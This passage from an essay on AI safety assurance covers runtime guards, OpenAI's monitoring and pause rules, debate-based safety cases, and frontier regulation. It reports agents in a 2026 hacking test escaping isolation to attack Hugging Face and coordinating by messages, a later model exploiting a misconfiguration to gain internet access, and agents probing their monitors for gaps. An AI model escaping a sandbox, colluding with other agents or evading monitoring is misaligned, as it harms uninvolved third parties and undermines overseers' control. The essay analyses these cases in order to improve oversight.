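These studies use models that outsiders can retrain, so they reveal little about the leading commercial models. They also measure the performance lost in making a model safer, which is different from the performance lost in showing that it is safe. Even if safety training has reduced a model's reasoning ability by a third, there is no assurance that the model is safe if nobody can trust the tests.

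OpenAI's measures in 2026 give some idea of the resources that evidence and supervision require. Its monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company also paused some training for two weeks, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that its new requirements slow the release of models. None of this makes an answer less accurate, but the company spends money and time, and users wait longer for the next model.

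### Trusting the model or guarding it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways of assuring a system that contains AI. In the trustworthiness perspective, engineers test, analyse and improve the AI component until they can claim some confidence in its behaviour. In the dependability perspective, engineers assume as little as possible about the component and rely on a separately assured guard, as in runtime assurance. A design can combine the two, as when a learned guard monitors the model and a simpler conventional guard monitors the learned one.

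They favour guards where possible because assurance for critical systems depends on nearly complete understanding, which engineers can have of a short program but not of a large neural network. The National Academies committee likewise concludes that existing verification methods cannot feasibly scale to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general models that developers build applications on.

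Whether a guard is possible depends on what information it needs. The delivery company can put the refund limit in ordinary code between the agent and the bank, and that code will reject a payment of 5,000 regardless of the agent's reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby give a more ambitious example, in which a language model translates an engineer's informal requirements into formal logic. A conventional verification tool checks the translation and returns any errors, and the model revises the translation until it passes.

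A guard against helping plagiarists would need to understand the situation at least as well as the model does, so it would probably contain another AI system, which would also need assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that building general rules such as ethical principles into guards cannot assure a general-purpose model. They doubt that guards and monitors will be enough for advanced language models, and recommend that developers give each application's builders ways to add their own guards and monitors. Their preference for guards is sound, but it works better for the refund agent than for the model as a whole.

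OpenAI uses both kinds of protection. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, limits what a model can reach without analysing what the model is doing, so it is fairly close to the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby prefer. Learned classifiers also inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and automated investigators examine anything suspicious. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff should then pause the activity if they cannot dismiss the alert as false within another 30. Even if the company meets these targets, an agent could do a good deal in the up to an hour before it is paused, whereas the monitor on the pavement robot checked every command before the robot carried it out.

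Multiplying a controller's failure rate by the probability of a fault in its monitor assumes that the controller is no more dangerous when the monitor has a fault. This assumption may not hold for an agent with hacking skills. Unlike a neural network that steers a car, such an agent may look for gaps in its monitor and attempt dangerous actions where it finds them.

### An escape during testing

In July 2026 agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. A regulator counting harms would have to decide whether this was one failure or 700. Because the agents exchanged messages, the regulator could not treat them as 1,200 separate trials.

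After the attack, OpenAI paused some work, isolated its agents more strictly and extended its monitoring. It now says that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Yet in September another internal model exploited a misconfiguration and briefly gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and resumed training on 1 October with no live internet access. Later that month, according to Singh, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

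Learning from outcomes normally works this way. A failure reveals a weakness, engineers correct it, and the next failure happens in a different way. This is acceptable when each failure does limited damage, as in the staged release of the delivery vehicle. Here, a test damaged a company that had not agreed to take part. Because this happened before any release, limiting the number of users would not have prevented it.

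*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows where the limit lies. Debate is a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. To show that the resulting system is safe, a developer must defend four claims:

- Training has brought the system close to a stable outcome of the debate game.
- In such an outcome, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
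- The error rate does not drift past a limit *ε* during use.
- The system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate.

Monitoring can help check the claim about drift. The last claim is reasonable for refunds, where one mistake costs 50 and the company can correct it. If a single mistake could shut down a hospital network, it isn't clear that any error rate above zero would be low enough, and no record can show that the rate is zero. A developer then has to limit what one mistake can do, for example by withholding access, and treat every escape as a reason to stop, even if it harmed nobody. California applied the same reasoning when it banned Waymo's freeway trips.

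### What current rules fix

None of the main arrangements for general-purpose models fixes a permitted rate of harm.

| Arrangement | What it fixes | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards, once a model reaches a capability threshold | OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee |
| OpenAI's proposal for training runs | Mainly a process, with some safeguards | Senior leaders, each with a veto |
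| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Mainly processes, plus cybersecurity | The developer, which reports serious incidents to the European Commission |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before release. One at the "Critical" level could open new routes and needs safeguards during development as well. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The threshold therefore measures ability, and more capable models need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk, so somebody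 at OpenAI still has to decide how much is sufficient. But the thresholds do affect how OpenAI treats its models. When it decided in August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking, it extended monitoring to all of the model's work with tools.

Other developers have similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve, the first of them piloted in September 2023.

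*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should explain why those models are safe enough to develop or release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It treats full safety cases as a distant goal and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the training team would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report. Any senior reviewer could stop the run, and training would pause automatically if staff failed to respond to a priority alert in time. These rules would have applied to the stage at which the September escape occurred, but they don't cover the use of finished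 models.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to using safety cases to set the pace of AI development. The objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgement under strong pressure to continue, so companies might carry on as before, but with the reviewers' approval. Westover would prefer blunt limits now, such as barring models less than six months old from AI research. Like other prescriptive requirements, such a limit can be checked by an inspector but does not account for how dangerous a particular model is.

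The objection is strong against using safety cases as permission to proceed, particularly when everyone with a veto works for the developer. It is weaker against writing safety cases at all, because a written argument gives critics a definite claim to attack, and an honest team that cannot complete the argument learns that its case for safety has a gap. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent".

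The European Union's AI law of 2024 places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of those with "systemic risk". As Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the duties, developers must evaluate these models, test them against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents and energy use. They may comply by following a code of practice. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer assurance cases, because other industries learned from hard experience that assurance has to address the hazards of a specific system. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers these duties, applies mainly to models the company has released, and only in some cases to internal ones. Yet the UK government's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development. The institute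 wants to help set technical standards but does not seek to impose requirements.

On 1 December 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed limit on capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and do not reflect improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. The company has published its own scores, but they come from private code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.
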